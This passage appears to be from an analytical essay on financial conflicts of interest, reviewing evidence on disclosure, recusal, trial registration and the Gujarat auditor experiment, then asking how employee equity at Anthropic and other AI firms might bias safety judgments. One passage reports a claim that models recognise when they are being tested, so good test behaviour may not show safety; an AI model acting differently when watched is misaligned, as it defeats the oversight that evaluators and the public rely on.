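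These advisers gave up a few dollars at most. Sah and Loewenstein argue that disclosure should work for larger sums too, because a bigger payment is more tempting but also more embarrassing to reveal. They have little evidence for this outside the laboratory. After the District of Columbia made drug companies disclose their marketing spending, that spending fell between 2007 and 2010, but Sah and Loewenstein can't tell whether doctors or companies caused the fall. An expert who already holds valuable shares would have to give up far more than these advisers did.

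### How doctors read a funding statement

Medical journals ask authors to declare funding and conflicts of interest so that readers can allow for them. Experiments on whether doctors do so have given mixed results. A 2012 study by Kesselheim and colleagues found that doctors thought less of hypothetical trials when the summary mentioned industry funding, regardless of the trial's quality.

*Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* (Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues, 2014) used summaries of 75 real industry-funded drug trials with favourable conclusions, replacing the names of the drugs and authors. Each of 354 French general practitioners read one summary. A third of the doctors saw no mention of funding, a third saw the funder's name, and a third saw the funder's name and the authors' financial ties.

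| Average rating out of 10 | No mention | Funder named | Funder and authors' ties named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the conclusions | 3.6 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| Benefit of the treatment | 5.0 | 4.8 | 4.1 |

None of these differences was statistically significant, but the trial could reliably detect only large effects, of about 1.3 points or more. When the summary named both funder and ties, doctors rated the benefit 0.8 points lower, with an interval from 1.7 points lower to almost no change, so a moderate reduction is quite possible. The doctors were also unusually sceptical, perhaps because they all taught or supervised students part-time at a university, and their scepticism left less room for their confidence to fall.

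*The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* reports a randomised trial among Dutch psychiatrists. Disclosing industry funding did not change how reliable or relevant they found a trial of an invented drug. Psychiatrists who received visits from company representatives or money from companies found the drug trial more credible than their colleagues did.

Even a doctor who wants to discount a company's trial may not know how much to discount it. Investors who read underwriters' share recommendations had the same problem.

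### Excluding people with ties

An institution can also keep conflicted people out of a decision or ask them to recuse themselves. The best evidence on what this might achieve comes from the committees of outside experts who advise the FDA on drugs. Their votes matter, since the agency acted in line with them in most cases between 2010 and 2021, according to *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*. When the agency and its advisers disagreed, the agency was usually the one favouring approval.

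Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*, studied the votes and declared interests of 1,379 committee members. The data covered almost 16,000 votes at about 380 meetings over 15 years, according to the journal's publisher (Milbank, 2016). Members whose only financial ties were to the drug's maker tended to vote in its favour, while those with ties to several companies did not.

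One explanation is that ties to competitors cancel out, since someone who consults for three makers of heart drugs has less reason to help one of them. Another is that many companies want to hire the most respected experts, who may be harder to influence. Either way, a rule that excludes everyone with any tie would remove many members who showed no sign of bias.

*Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, another study of the FDA's committees, casts doubt on whether financial ties matter much. Using the agency's own narrow definition of a conflict, it found a consistent but weak link between conflicts and votes for approval. With a broader definition, conflicted members were significantly less likely to vote for approval. Members' expertise and other characteristics were more strongly related to their votes.

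Gaffney (2015), in *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds*, reported on research that found conflicts of interest had little practical effect on the outcome of votes. That is compatible with bias in individual members. Suppose 12 members of a 13-member committee are equally likely to vote either way, and a financial tie makes the thirteenth 60% likely to vote yes instead of 50%. The thirteenth vote decides the outcome only if the others split six to six, which happens 23% of the time. The financial tie therefore raises the chance of approval by only about two percentage points (0.10 × 0.23).

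Excluding people can also make a judgment worse if the replacements know less. A judge's typical error depends on both bias and random error:

typical error² = bias² + random error²

Suppose an expert with a financial stake overrates drugs by 10 points on some scale and has a random error of 5 points, for a typical error of about 11 points. An outsider with no bias but a random error of 15 points would do worse. If the expert's bias were 15 points, the expert's typical error would be about 16 and the outsider would do slightly better. So the case for excluding experts with stakes depends on how large their bias is and how much expertise the institution would lose. In 2014 Pham-Kanter noted that Congress had recently relaxed the FDA's rules on conflicts of interest.

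Exclusion also covers only ties that the rules recognise. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, note that the FDA has paid less attention to committee members who represent patients and consumers, some of whom are active in groups that drug companies fund.

### Fixing the method in advance

Registration leaves the expert in place but removes some of their choices. Someone who measures many outcomes and reports only the best one can make a useless drug look good. Each outcome for such a drug has about a 2.5% chance of showing a significant benefit by luck. With ten unrelated outcomes, the chance that at least one does is 22% (1 − 0.975¹⁰). Registration requires researchers to name their main outcome publicly beforehand, so readers can check whether they changed it later.

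*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of heart drugs and dietary supplements that a US government institute funded. None of the 30 published before 2000 had been registered in advance, and 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. All 25 published from 2000 onwards had been registered, and only two (8%) found a significant benefit.

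Twelve of the 25 registered trials found a significant benefit on a heart-related outcome other than their main one. If the researchers had been free to call that the main outcome, 48% to 56% of the registered trials could have reported success, depending on how many of the two successful trials are among the twelve. That is close to the earlier 57%, so choosing outcomes after the fact could explain nearly all of the difference.

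Kaplan and Irvin also considered other explanations. The trials used placebos about as often before 2000 as afterwards, so stronger comparison treatments are unlikely to be the reason. Publication bias is also unlikely, since the institute publishes nearly all of its large trials and hiding failures would have raised the success rate. But registration began for all of these trials at about the same time, so anything else that changed around 2000 could have contributed. Deaths are a useful check because researchers have less freedom in how they count them. Five of the 24 earlier trials that reported deaths found a significant reduction, compared with at most one of the 25 later ones. This difference could be due to chance, but it may mean that the later treatments were also less effective.

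The fall from 57% to 8% in these trials suggests how much freedom researchers had to find favorable results, whatever their reasons for wanting them. It doesn't measure financial bias, because the trials were mostly government-funded. Evidence on company funding is consistent with this, since Oostrom found a sponsorship effect of roughly zero in preregistered trials.

### Limiting contact with sales staff

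Some hospitals and medical schools restrict drug companies' access to their doctors. These rules remove both the free lunches and the sales talks, so they can work even though nobody knows which of the two changes prescribing.

In Gharbia and colleagues' review of painkiller prescribing, all six comparisons of such policies pointed towards less prescribing where institutions restricted marketing. If the comparisons were independent and the policies had no effect, the chance of all six pointing that way would be 1 in 64. But the review drew 44 comparisons from ten studies, so some of the six probably share data. Hospitals that adopt these limits may also be more cautious about painkillers in other ways. The number of comparisons that point one way doesn't show how large the effect is.

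Limits on marketing to doctors apply before doctors form a view, and the experiments on commissions suggest that intervening is most effective at that point. These limits do not address shares that an expert already owns.

### Changing who pays pollution auditors

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports the strongest measured effect, from a two-year experiment on factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute have had to choose and pay a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollution and reports to the regulator.

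This system already had safeguards on paper. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certificates every two years. A firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed a false report. Yet factories paid about $480 for an audit, when taking the measurements properly at a typical textile plant would have cost around $800, so auditors were evidently not taking all of them.

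Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on 473 factories and randomly chose about half for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half received about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter $700.

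Near the end of the experiment, engineers also made unannounced visits to factories audited under the old system. The auditors had reported 7% of these factories as over the legal limit for airborne particles, while the engineers found 59%. The auditors reported 73% of readings as just under the limit, when only 19% were. They seem to have invented numbers that would pass without attracting attention.

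Under the old system, the engineers found 56% of readings across all pollutants within the limit. Auditors falsely reported another 29% of readings as within it, which was roughly two-thirds of those that should have failed. The new system cut these false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported more pollution at the factories where the new rules applied. Better auditors or extra income can't explain the improvement, because the same firms, with the same income, audited both kinds of factory.

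Factories under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations six months after the last audits. Nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. This matches how the regulator behaved. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. Limiting the influence of a few very dirty factories in the comparison group lowers the estimated reduction to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

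Because Duflo and colleagues introduced the parts together, they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests the payments had their own effect. The parts also seem to depend on one another. Without random assignment, a factory could still shop for a lenient auditor. Without spot checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and go on inventing readings, or take a bribe. If the fee were too low, an honest auditor would lose money.

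The tentative estimates are $1,300 per factory for the costs and $7,300 for the benefits of cleaner air and water. Two years may be too short to reveal problems such as auditors and engineers starting to collude.

### Comparing the effects

The results can't be ranked by size alone because they use different units, and some come from randomized experiments while others come from comparisons over time or between people.

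| Safeguard | Source | Randomised? | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosing a conflict the adviser can't avoid | Sah and Loewenstein | Yes | Advice 92 dots too high, compared with 29 without disclosure |
| Disclosing a conflict the adviser can refuse | Sah and Loewenstein | Yes | 33% accepted the conflict, compared with 63% |
| Naming a trial's funder and its authors' ties | Buffel du Vaure and colleagues | Yes | Confidence of 3.2 out of 10, compared with 3.6; could be chance |
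| Excluding committee members with ties | Pham-Kanter | No | Indirect: members tied only to the drug's maker favoured it, members with several ties did not |
| Registering the main outcome in advance | Kaplan and Irvin | No | 8% of trials found a benefit, compared with 57% |
| Restricting marketing to doctors | Gharbia and colleagues | No | Less prescribing in all six comparisons |
| Random assignment, pooled pay, spot checks and accuracy bonuses | Duflo and colleagues | Yes | False passes down by about 80% |

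The Gujarat auditors had much room to improve because many were reporting numbers they had not measured. The same reform might do much less for experts who already report what they believe.

### When nobody can check the answer

The engineers in Gujarat could check an auditor's reading by measuring the same pollutant at the same outlet days later. Spot checks and accuracy bonuses need an independent measure like this, and many expert judgments have none.

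Random assignment and pooled pay don't require monitoring. Duflo and colleagues expect that higher pay without monitoring would have changed little, but they studied auditors who knew their reports were false. An auditor who is trying to be honest might judge better simply because no client can dismiss them. In experiments by Moore and colleagues, agents on a flat fee still favoured their own side, which suggests that changing the form of pay is not enough by itself. But those agents each represented a client, and an auditor whom a regulator assigns and pays would not.

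Disclosure can help an audience correct an expert's advice if someone has measured the bias by comparing the past judgments of that expert, or of similar experts, with what turned out to be true. In the example of the expert who overrates drugs by 10 points, an audience that knew the size of the bias could subtract it and be left with an error of only 5 points. Even without such a record, disclosure can discourage people from taking on a conflict of interest.

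Registration, exclusion and limits on marketing all work even when nobody knows the right answer. With registration, for example, a reader can see that a trial's main outcome has changed without knowing whether the drug works. But registration helps only if the question comes down to something researchers can define in advance and then measure. Exclusion requires a replacement who understands the subject and has no stake, and such people are hard to find in a field where most experts work for the companies they would be judging.

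Checking only some of the judgments may also be enough. The Gujarat engineers repeated only a fifth of the readings, and the auditors did not know which. Suppose an expert judges 100 questions, 20 of which will have a clear answer within a year. Paying for accuracy on those 20 would give the expert a reason to be careful on all 100, as long as they couldn't tell in advance which would be checked.

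## Why findings about doctors and bankers may or may not apply to AI researchers

Most people who know the strongest AI systems well work for the companies that build them, and many own shares in those companies. Most research on financial stakes is about other professions, so applying it to AI researchers depends on assumptions that need checking.

### What the staff own

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, at $83 each. At that price its 5,300 employees held about $232 billion, or $44 million each on average, according to Fore (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee*. Separately, the seven founders held about $19.9 billion each. The employee total roughly matches the company's filings. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO*, reports that employees held 1.8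 billion options to buy shares at an average of $2.91, and over 1.1 billion other shares or rights to shares. At $83 that comes to about $235 billion.

The average is misleading because early employees own so much more than recent ones. Cameron cites estimates that up to 2,800 employees held more than $10 million and about 600 of them more than $100 million. Since 2,800 is just over half the staff, the typical employee held about $10 million, less than a quarter of the average. The other 2,500 held at most $25 billion together, so the richer half had at least $207 billion. The estimates come from a model and don't separate researchers from other staff.

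Even $10 million is a large stake by the standards of medical research. James Wilson's share of Genovo was worth about $13.5 million in 2000.

The value of these holdings can also change quickly. Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on their first day, a Thursday, and had fallen to around $88 by the following Monday, according to *There are now more centimillionaires at Anthropic than all of L.A* (Fore, 2026). An employee whose shares were worth $10 million at the offer price would have had $11.7 million on Thursday and about $10.6 million on Monday.

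Employees other than the founders could sell 10% of their stock on the first day, and can sell another 35% after the company reports its 2026 earnings. They must keep the remaining 55% for longer, even if their opinion of the company changes.

Anthropic's founders have pledged to give 80% of their equity to charity, which would leave each of them about $4 billion. Staff have made pledges too. An employee commenting on Carlsmith's *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic* (2025), a post by a philosopher about to join the company, explained that Anthropic adds three dollars for each dollar that relatively early staff give, on up to half of their equity. For later staff, it adds one dollar for each dollar, on up to a quarter.

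A pledge changes who receives the money, but the amount still depends on the share price. Suppose an early employee with $10 million in shares pledges half, and charities receive $20 million with the match. If the match also rises and falls with the share price, a 10% fall costs the employee $500,000 and the charities $2 million. An employee who cares about those charities could have a larger stake in the company's success than before.

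The figures for OpenAI cover only the shares that staff have sold, not those they still hold. In October 2025, more than 600 current and former employees sold $6.6 billion of shares, about $11 million each on average, according to Tech Brew's *75 new OpenAI millionaires*. About 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires*, so the others averaged about $8 million at most. OpenAI bought back about $7 billion more in shares from staff in August 2026. SpaceX, the rocket company that also owns the AI developer xAI, went public in June 2026. Roughly 400 of its current and former employees then had stakes worth more than $100 million, according to Fore (2026), in *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*. SpaceX's shareholding staff include welders as well as executives,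 so many of them do not work on AI.

### The argument

The case for expecting bias has four premises:

1. Money that depends on one answer shifts experts' judgment towards that answer.
2. Shares in an AI company are money that depends on particular answers, such as whether its next model is safe to release.
3. Nothing about AI researchers or their work prevents the shift.
4. Existing safeguards do not remove it.

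If all four are true, AI researchers who hold shares are on average more favourable to their company than they would be without the shares. The argument doesn't give the size of the shift, and it can't show that any one researcher is biased.

There is good evidence that small sums of money shift judgment, though the average shift is small. The evidence on large holdings is conflicting, as the studies of trial authors who held shares showed. Much of the drug literature doesn't show whether money shifts judgment, because publication bias alone can produce a sponsorship effect. An AI company could mislead outsiders in the same way, by publishing only its reassuring safety tests, even if none of its researchers were biased.

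### Forecasts that nobody can check yet

The studies of trials, auditors and home purchases all had some benchmark for checking judgments, even if it came late. Nobody can yet check a forecast that a future AI system will or won't escape human control, so findings about doctors and bankers might not carry over to such forecasts.

When forecasts can't be checked, bias is hard to measure but no less likely. Google's employees lost their optimism while using a prediction market, where they learned every quarter whether they had been right. People forecasting the effects of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) get no such feedback to correct them.

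Even tests of existing models can be ambiguous. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who quit Anthropic in September 2026, told Axios that models "know when they're being tested". If so, a model that behaves well in a test may be safe, or may have recognised the test. In Qiao's experiment, a payment moved beliefs most among people who seemed to settle on one of two explanations and ignore the other. A researcher who hopes that a model is safe might likewise settle on the explanation that it is.

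Some judgments about AI can be checked quickly, such as whether users will find a way around a model's restrictions in the first month after release. Researchers can learn from their mistakes on these judgments, so a financial stake should distort them less than it distorts forecasts about systems that don't exist yet.

### Which answer pays

A drug company's shareholders gain if its drugs work. It is less clear what an AI company's shareholders gain from, because warnings of danger can raise or lower its valuation. Some people suspect that the warnings are advertising, since a technology that could end humanity sounds powerful enough to be worth a lot of money.

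Warnings about AI can also hurt the company that issues them. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models. 新智元's *Anthropic安全叙事崩盘，内部员工慌了？* (2026), a sensational Chinese article that draws on New York Times reporting, argues that the company had invited the order by stressing how dangerous its models were. It also describes staff wondering whether their shares would become worthless overnight.

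*Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its latest model by at least six weeks to improve its security and safety. Anthropic's shares jumped, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Days earlier, *OpenAI and Anthropic staff fear top AI models are too dangerous* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) had warned investors that models held back for safety earn no revenue. This one rise is weak evidence that caution benefits shareholders, partly because Amodei also called for the whole industry to slow down, and investors may have liked the prospect of rivals facing the same limits.

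So the objection is partly right, and it changes which bias to expect. The table gives a rough guess at how the shares would respond if people came to believe various claims.

| Claim | Likely effect on the company's shares |
|---|---|
| AI will soon do most valuable work | Rise |
| AI is dangerous, and this company handles the danger best | Rise |
| The next model needs six more weeks of safety work | Small, in either direction |
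| The company's strongest model can't be made safe to sell | Fall |
| Nobody should build more powerful AI for now | Large fall |

On this view, shares would make researchers too confident in their own company's methods and too sure that it must keep building, rather than complacent about AI in general. Coxon described something similar at Anthropic, where there is sometimes "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China" that can help justify pushing ahead.

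In his essay, Amodei defends the beliefs that matter most to the share price: that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, and that building AI safely is possible. He adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". These beliefs may well be correct, and Amodei had warned about AI's dangers long before the company went public. But if a financial stake has any effect, it would do the most harm by biasing these beliefs.

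Anthropic's prospectus also suggests that investors dislike at least some safety spending. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, that it plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Mowshowitz also concluded that Anthropic would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did. About a month later, Anthropic announced the six-week delay.

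### A danger that shareholders share

If an AI system killed everyone, shareholders in the company that built it would die too, so they seem to have a strong reason to judge the danger accurately.

The mortgage managers are a useful test of whether sharing a risk protects people's judgment from bias. Their own homes were at risk in a crash, but they were no more cautious than other well-paid people.

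The comparison is imperfect. Losing money on a house is much less serious than dying, and AI researchers discuss catastrophe openly, while most of the managers seem not to have expected a crash. Still, the managers' home purchases show that people can miss a risk even when they are exposed to it themselves.

Shareholders also have no more reason than anyone else to avoid a catastrophe that would kill everyone. Suppose releasing a model would add $1 million to the value of a researcher's shares but carry a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone. An outsider would face the same risk without the $1 million, so the shares only add to the researcher's reasons to favour release.

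If a model caused a scandal that cut the share price by 30%, a researcher with $10 million in shares would lose $3 million, while most outsiders would lose nothing. Owning shares could therefore make staff more careful about smaller accidents that would soon lower the share price, but less careful about remote failures that would hurt everybody.

### People who joined because of their views

AI companies' staff may also differ from outsiders because of who joins. Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, mainly because they felt that OpenAI's leaders were not taking safety seriously enough, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026). Most of its early employees came from the AI safety community.

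These people were probably more worried about AI than the public was, but also more likely to think a careful company should build it. Someone who thought nobody should build it would have had little reason to apply. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher whom Nolan quotes, says many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely to "get everyone killed". The typical view inside Anthropic could have differed from theirs before anyone there owned a share.

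Carlsmith is a clear example of someone whose views came before the equity. When leaving to help design Claude's character at Anthropic, Carlsmith wrote that the technology companies like it were building had at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk. Shares can't have produced those opinions, which went against the interests of a future shareholder.

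Anthropic also tries to select people who care less about money. Fore reports that interviewers ask candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock fell to zero. One candidate admitted they would not be happy. Others can easily prepare a better answer, and some pay more than $4,000 for interview coaching.

Selection alone could explain the difference between insiders and outsiders, but people can still become biased after they join, whatever their reasons for joining. Suppose a researcher joins believing there is a 20% chance of catastrophe and three years later puts it at 10%. The researcher may have learned something reassuring, or may have grown rich from the company and found reassuring evidence easier to accept.

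Staff seem to believe in their company's prospects. When Anthropic let employees sell shares earlier in 2026, they sold less than the $5 billion to $6 billion that investors had reportedly offered to buy, according to 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial site. Some may simply have expected a better price after the company went public. As with the Canadian advisers who bought their own funds, keeping the shares suggests that employees' belief is sincere but doesn't show where it came from.

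### Shareholders who raise the alarm

Many people who own shares in AI companies say things that could lower the share price. Axios reported in November 2026 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' most powerful models can be safely released. The report cited more than two dozen sources, according to Raw Story's *Horror spreads as AI staffers secretly terrified new models* (2026). Several employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also signed a public call to prohibit superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe.

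These warnings are evidence that owning shares doesn't silence or persuade every researcher, but it could still have a smaller effect. For example, if 70 of 100 researchers would be alarmed without shares and 55 are alarmed with them, the shares have changed 15 minds, and most of the group still sounds the alarm.

If shares do bias people towards reassurance, a shareholder's warning deserves more weight than a neutral expert's. Suppose a neutral expert calls 80 of 100 unsafe models unsafe, and mistakenly says the same of 20 of 100 safe ones. A shareholder who leans towards "safe" does so for 60 of the unsafe models and 5 of the safe ones. The likelihood ratios are then:

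| Verdict | Neutral expert | Shareholder |
|---|---|---|
| "Unsafe" | 80 / 20 = 4 | 60 / 5 = 12 |
| "Safe" | 80 / 20 = 4 | 95 / 40 = 2.4 |

A listener should therefore discount a shareholder's reassurance, but take a warning more seriously if it would cost the shareholder money. A general statement that AI is dangerous might not cost the shareholder money.

Coxon did give up his shares by leaving Anthropic after four months, because employees must stay for six before any of their shares vest, or become theirs to keep. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios. In a warning posted online, which has had more than 115 million views, he wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that "this is not a marketing stunt". Other researchers have resigned over safety, but Axios notes that they had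 worked for years and presumably already had their stock.

Giving up the shares is strong evidence that Coxon meant what he said, but not that he is right. He also still owns equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. A slowdown across the industry would probably lower its value, while a loss of confidence in Anthropic alone might raise it.

He is also one person, and the most worried employees are the most likely to resign, so his views don't show what a typical colleague would think without shares. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that pressure to race would eventually make the company cut corners.

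### What Anthropic staff say about their own shares

In the comments on Carlsmith's post, employees of an AI company who hold shares in it debate their own bias, which rarely happens in public. One commenter asked why Carlsmith felt comfortable taking equity. The commenter saw it as a basic precaution that people who evaluate a model shouldn't stand to lose huge sums if they find further training or deployment unsafe.

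Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real. People who hold equity and influence the company's choices would lose money by deciding in favour of safety, potentially a lot if the company dropped out of the race. This could bias their beliefs, and it could also lead them to choose what was best for a shareholder even if they saw the evidence clearly. Carlsmith decided to accept the equity, partly for the good that donations could do and partly for personal reasons such as freedom and family, and to reconsider later.

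Another employee with equity was less concerned. This employee had argued inside the company for commercially costly measures and had not noticed thinking about the shares while doing so. The employee thought that friends, colleagues and a stable, high-status job were much larger sources of bias, and that the value of the equity contributed only "a tiny tiny fraction". The employee had also made a legally binding pledge to give half of the equity to charity.

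A commenter replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences them, so not noticing an effect is poor evidence against one. The employee accepted that outsiders had good reason to doubt the claim.

The experiments support the commenter on this point, since agents in the study by Moore and colleagues reported less than half of their actual bias.

But the employee may be right that colleagues matter more than shares. If staff come to favour whatever they defend at work, as the law students did, paying them in cash instead of shares would remove only part of the bias. They would also still depend on the company for their salaries, as Carlsmith pointed out.

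Carlsmith considered several ways to reduce the conflict, including paying all staff, or only safety staff, in cash instead of equity while keeping their total pay the same. If safety staff gave up their equity without extra cash to replace it, their jobs would pay much less than other research jobs, and fewer good researchers might take them. Drug committees that exclude conflicted members also risk losing good experts.

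### Anthropic's position and its safeguards

Anthropic says its shareholders' interests won't determine its safety decisions. On the day it went public, Amodei said it would pace its work, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe", according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). He also said the company would not bend to business or political pressure, and that the extra money strengthened its resolve to do the right thing. A company spokesperson told Nolan that Anthropic remained true to its vision of putting "safety and humans at the center". The six-week delay, announced 11 days after the listing, is consistent with these promises.

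The promises address pressure that people recognise and can resist. They protect less against motivated reasoning, because the company would release a model once its staff were confident it was safe, and a financial stake could distort that confidence.

Anthropic's main structural safeguard is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes as an independent body of "financially disinterested trustees". The trust can appoint four of the seven directors. This goes further than disclosure because it separates the power to choose most of the board from share ownership.

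The trust has two weaknesses as a protection against bias. The first is that all seven founders and a majority of voting shareholders can together dissolve it, according to NPR. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could ally against the trustees in a dispute about whether to delay a model. The people with the most to lose from a delay would then have the final say.

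The other weakness is that trustees have to rely on what staff tell them. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute points out that the trustees make no day-to-day decisions (quoted in Tangermann, 2026, *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company*). If researchers who hold shares choose the tests and interpret an ambiguous result as reassuring, trustees with no financial stake may approve a release they would have stopped had they seen the evidence themselves.

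Outside testing would address this second weakness. Amodei has called for mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, and for evaluators with "employee-like access" inside AI companies. The effectiveness of such testing would depend on who chose and paid the evaluators, because an evaluator whom an AI company selects, pays and can replace would be in much the same position as the Gujarat auditors before the reform.

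## How large a bias the evidence predicts for AI researchers

Nobody has measured how much equity biases AI researchers, so an estimate has to borrow figures from other professions. To compare those figures, suppose the evidence on whether a model is safe to release is so evenly balanced that half of disinterested experts would say yes. How many of the same experts would say yes if they held valuable shares in the company?

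### Borrowed figures

| Finding | Measured effect | Shareholders who would say "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on a cancer drug after a small payment to the doctor | 4% rise | 52% |
| Favourable efficacy results in company-funded drug trials | Risk ratio 1.27 | 64% |
| Favourable results in trials with a shareholding author | Odds ratio 3.53 | 78% |

The first two rows multiply 50% by the measured ratio. The third converts 50% to odds of 1, multiplies by the odds ratio of 3.53, and converts back to a probability, which gives 3.53 / 4.53, or 78%.

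The 52% comes from doctors who mostly received meals. A shareholding worth millions would probably influence judgment at least as much as a meal, unless the meals worked only through gratitude or the sales talk that came with them. So 52% is a reasonable low estimate, but not a strict minimum.

The 64% figure is too high for this purpose because it includes publication bias, which Oostrom calculates accounts for 20% to 90% of the sponsorship effect, as well as any bias among investigators. Removing those shares from the 14-point excess over 50% leaves a figure between 51% and 61%. Some of the remaining excess reflects companies' choice of promising drugs and weak rivals, so a figure in the low or middle fifties is more defensible.

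The 78% figure is for people who own shares, but it is best treated as a high-end estimate. It rests on one study, which could not clearly separate the effect of owning shares from the effect of working for the company. That study's confidence interval runs from 61% to 89% on this scale. The cardiology study's more precise odds ratio of 1.04 translates to only 51%.

Averaging the two studies' odds ratios on a logarithmic scale gives about 1.9, or 66%, with equal weights, and about 1.3, or 57%, with weights proportional to each study's precision. Both averages are crude, because the results differ by more than chance easily explains.

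Experiments provide a check that selection can't distort. Moore and colleagues' two groups of auditors had approval rates of 29% and 21%, an odds ratio of about 1.5, or 61% on this scale. The distance from a neutral auditor is probably smaller than this gap between the groups. The two sides in Spamann's study of law students differed by 30 points, so each was perhaps 15 points from the middle, which gives 65%.

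Both experiments measured the effect of taking a side and did not vary how much money people stood to gain. Payments that Qiao assigned at random moved beliefs by only 1.7 points.

### Company and university researchers compared

Surveys of AI researchers are more direct evidence, although they sort people by employer, not shareholding. For the Pew Research Center report *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,013 experts in the United States between August and October 2024. They found the experts through lists of authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences.

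*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger survey, sent in June and July 2024 to 99,516 people around the world who had recently published AI papers. It analyses 4,260 replies, 77% of them from people in universities or research organisations. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 experts, of whom about two-thirds were academics and about 16% worked in industry.

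| Question | Company | University | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's impact on the US over 20 years will be positive | 63% | 55% | Pew Research Center |
| Little or no confidence that US companies will develop and use AI responsibly | 39% | 60% | McClain and colleagues |
| Hype is the biggest worry about AI | 7% | 4% | O’Donovan and colleagues |
| Companies should need explicit permission to train on text or images | 43% | 47% | O’Donovan and colleagues |
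| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated (1 = strongly disagree, 5 = strongly agree) | 3.57 | 3.27 | Field |
| Artificial general intelligence is too far away to worry about (same scale) | 2.93 | 3.18 | Field |

Company researchers were somewhat less worried about risk, and O'Donovan and colleagues also found them more likely to agree that the public worries too much about it. But experts in both sectors held similar views of the government's ability to regulate AI effectively, according to *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (2025), a chapter of the Pew report.

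Company researchers agreed slightly less with the statement that AGI is too far away to worry about, which is the closest the survey comes to a question about timelines. But Field's industry group had fewer than 20 people, so both gaps in that survey could easily be due to chance.

The largest gap by far, 21 points, is on whether companies can be trusted, which is also the question closest to the respondents' own interests. A financial stake would produce that pattern, but so would selection, since researchers who distrust AI companies have a good reason not to work for one. Company staff may also know something reassuring about how their employers behave. A single survey can't distinguish these explanations because it doesn't record what people thought before they took the job.

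Financial stakes explain the worry about hype less well. Shareholders gain when people overrate the technology, yet company researchers were more likely than academics to name hype as their main concern.

Field's third group, AI safety researchers, illustrates how much selection can matter. They scored 1.57 on whether catastrophic risks are overstated, 1.7 points below other academics. Academics and industry researchers were only 0.3 points apart. Most of the safety researchers came from one fellowship for people who want to work on AI safety, so their views presumably differed from other academics' mainly because of who applied and what they had read.

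Differences in who works where could also explain part of the gap. In the Pew survey, 63% of male experts expected AI to have a positive impact, compared with 36% of women. If men made up 85% of the company experts and 70% of the university experts, and employers had no effect on anyone's opinion, the company group would still be four points more positive, about half of the observed gap.

These surveys can at least help check whether the borrowed figures are plausible. Among company experts, 61% did not report low confidence in companies, compared with 40% of university experts. That odds ratio of about 2.3 would move a 50% verdict to 70%. If selection and inside knowledge push in the same direction as the financial stake, the stake accounts for less than that.

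But a "private company" in the Pew survey could be any business with staff who work on AI, and few respondents can have held as much equity as a typical Anthropic employee does now. Opinions have also probably changed since 2024. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) covers a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems.

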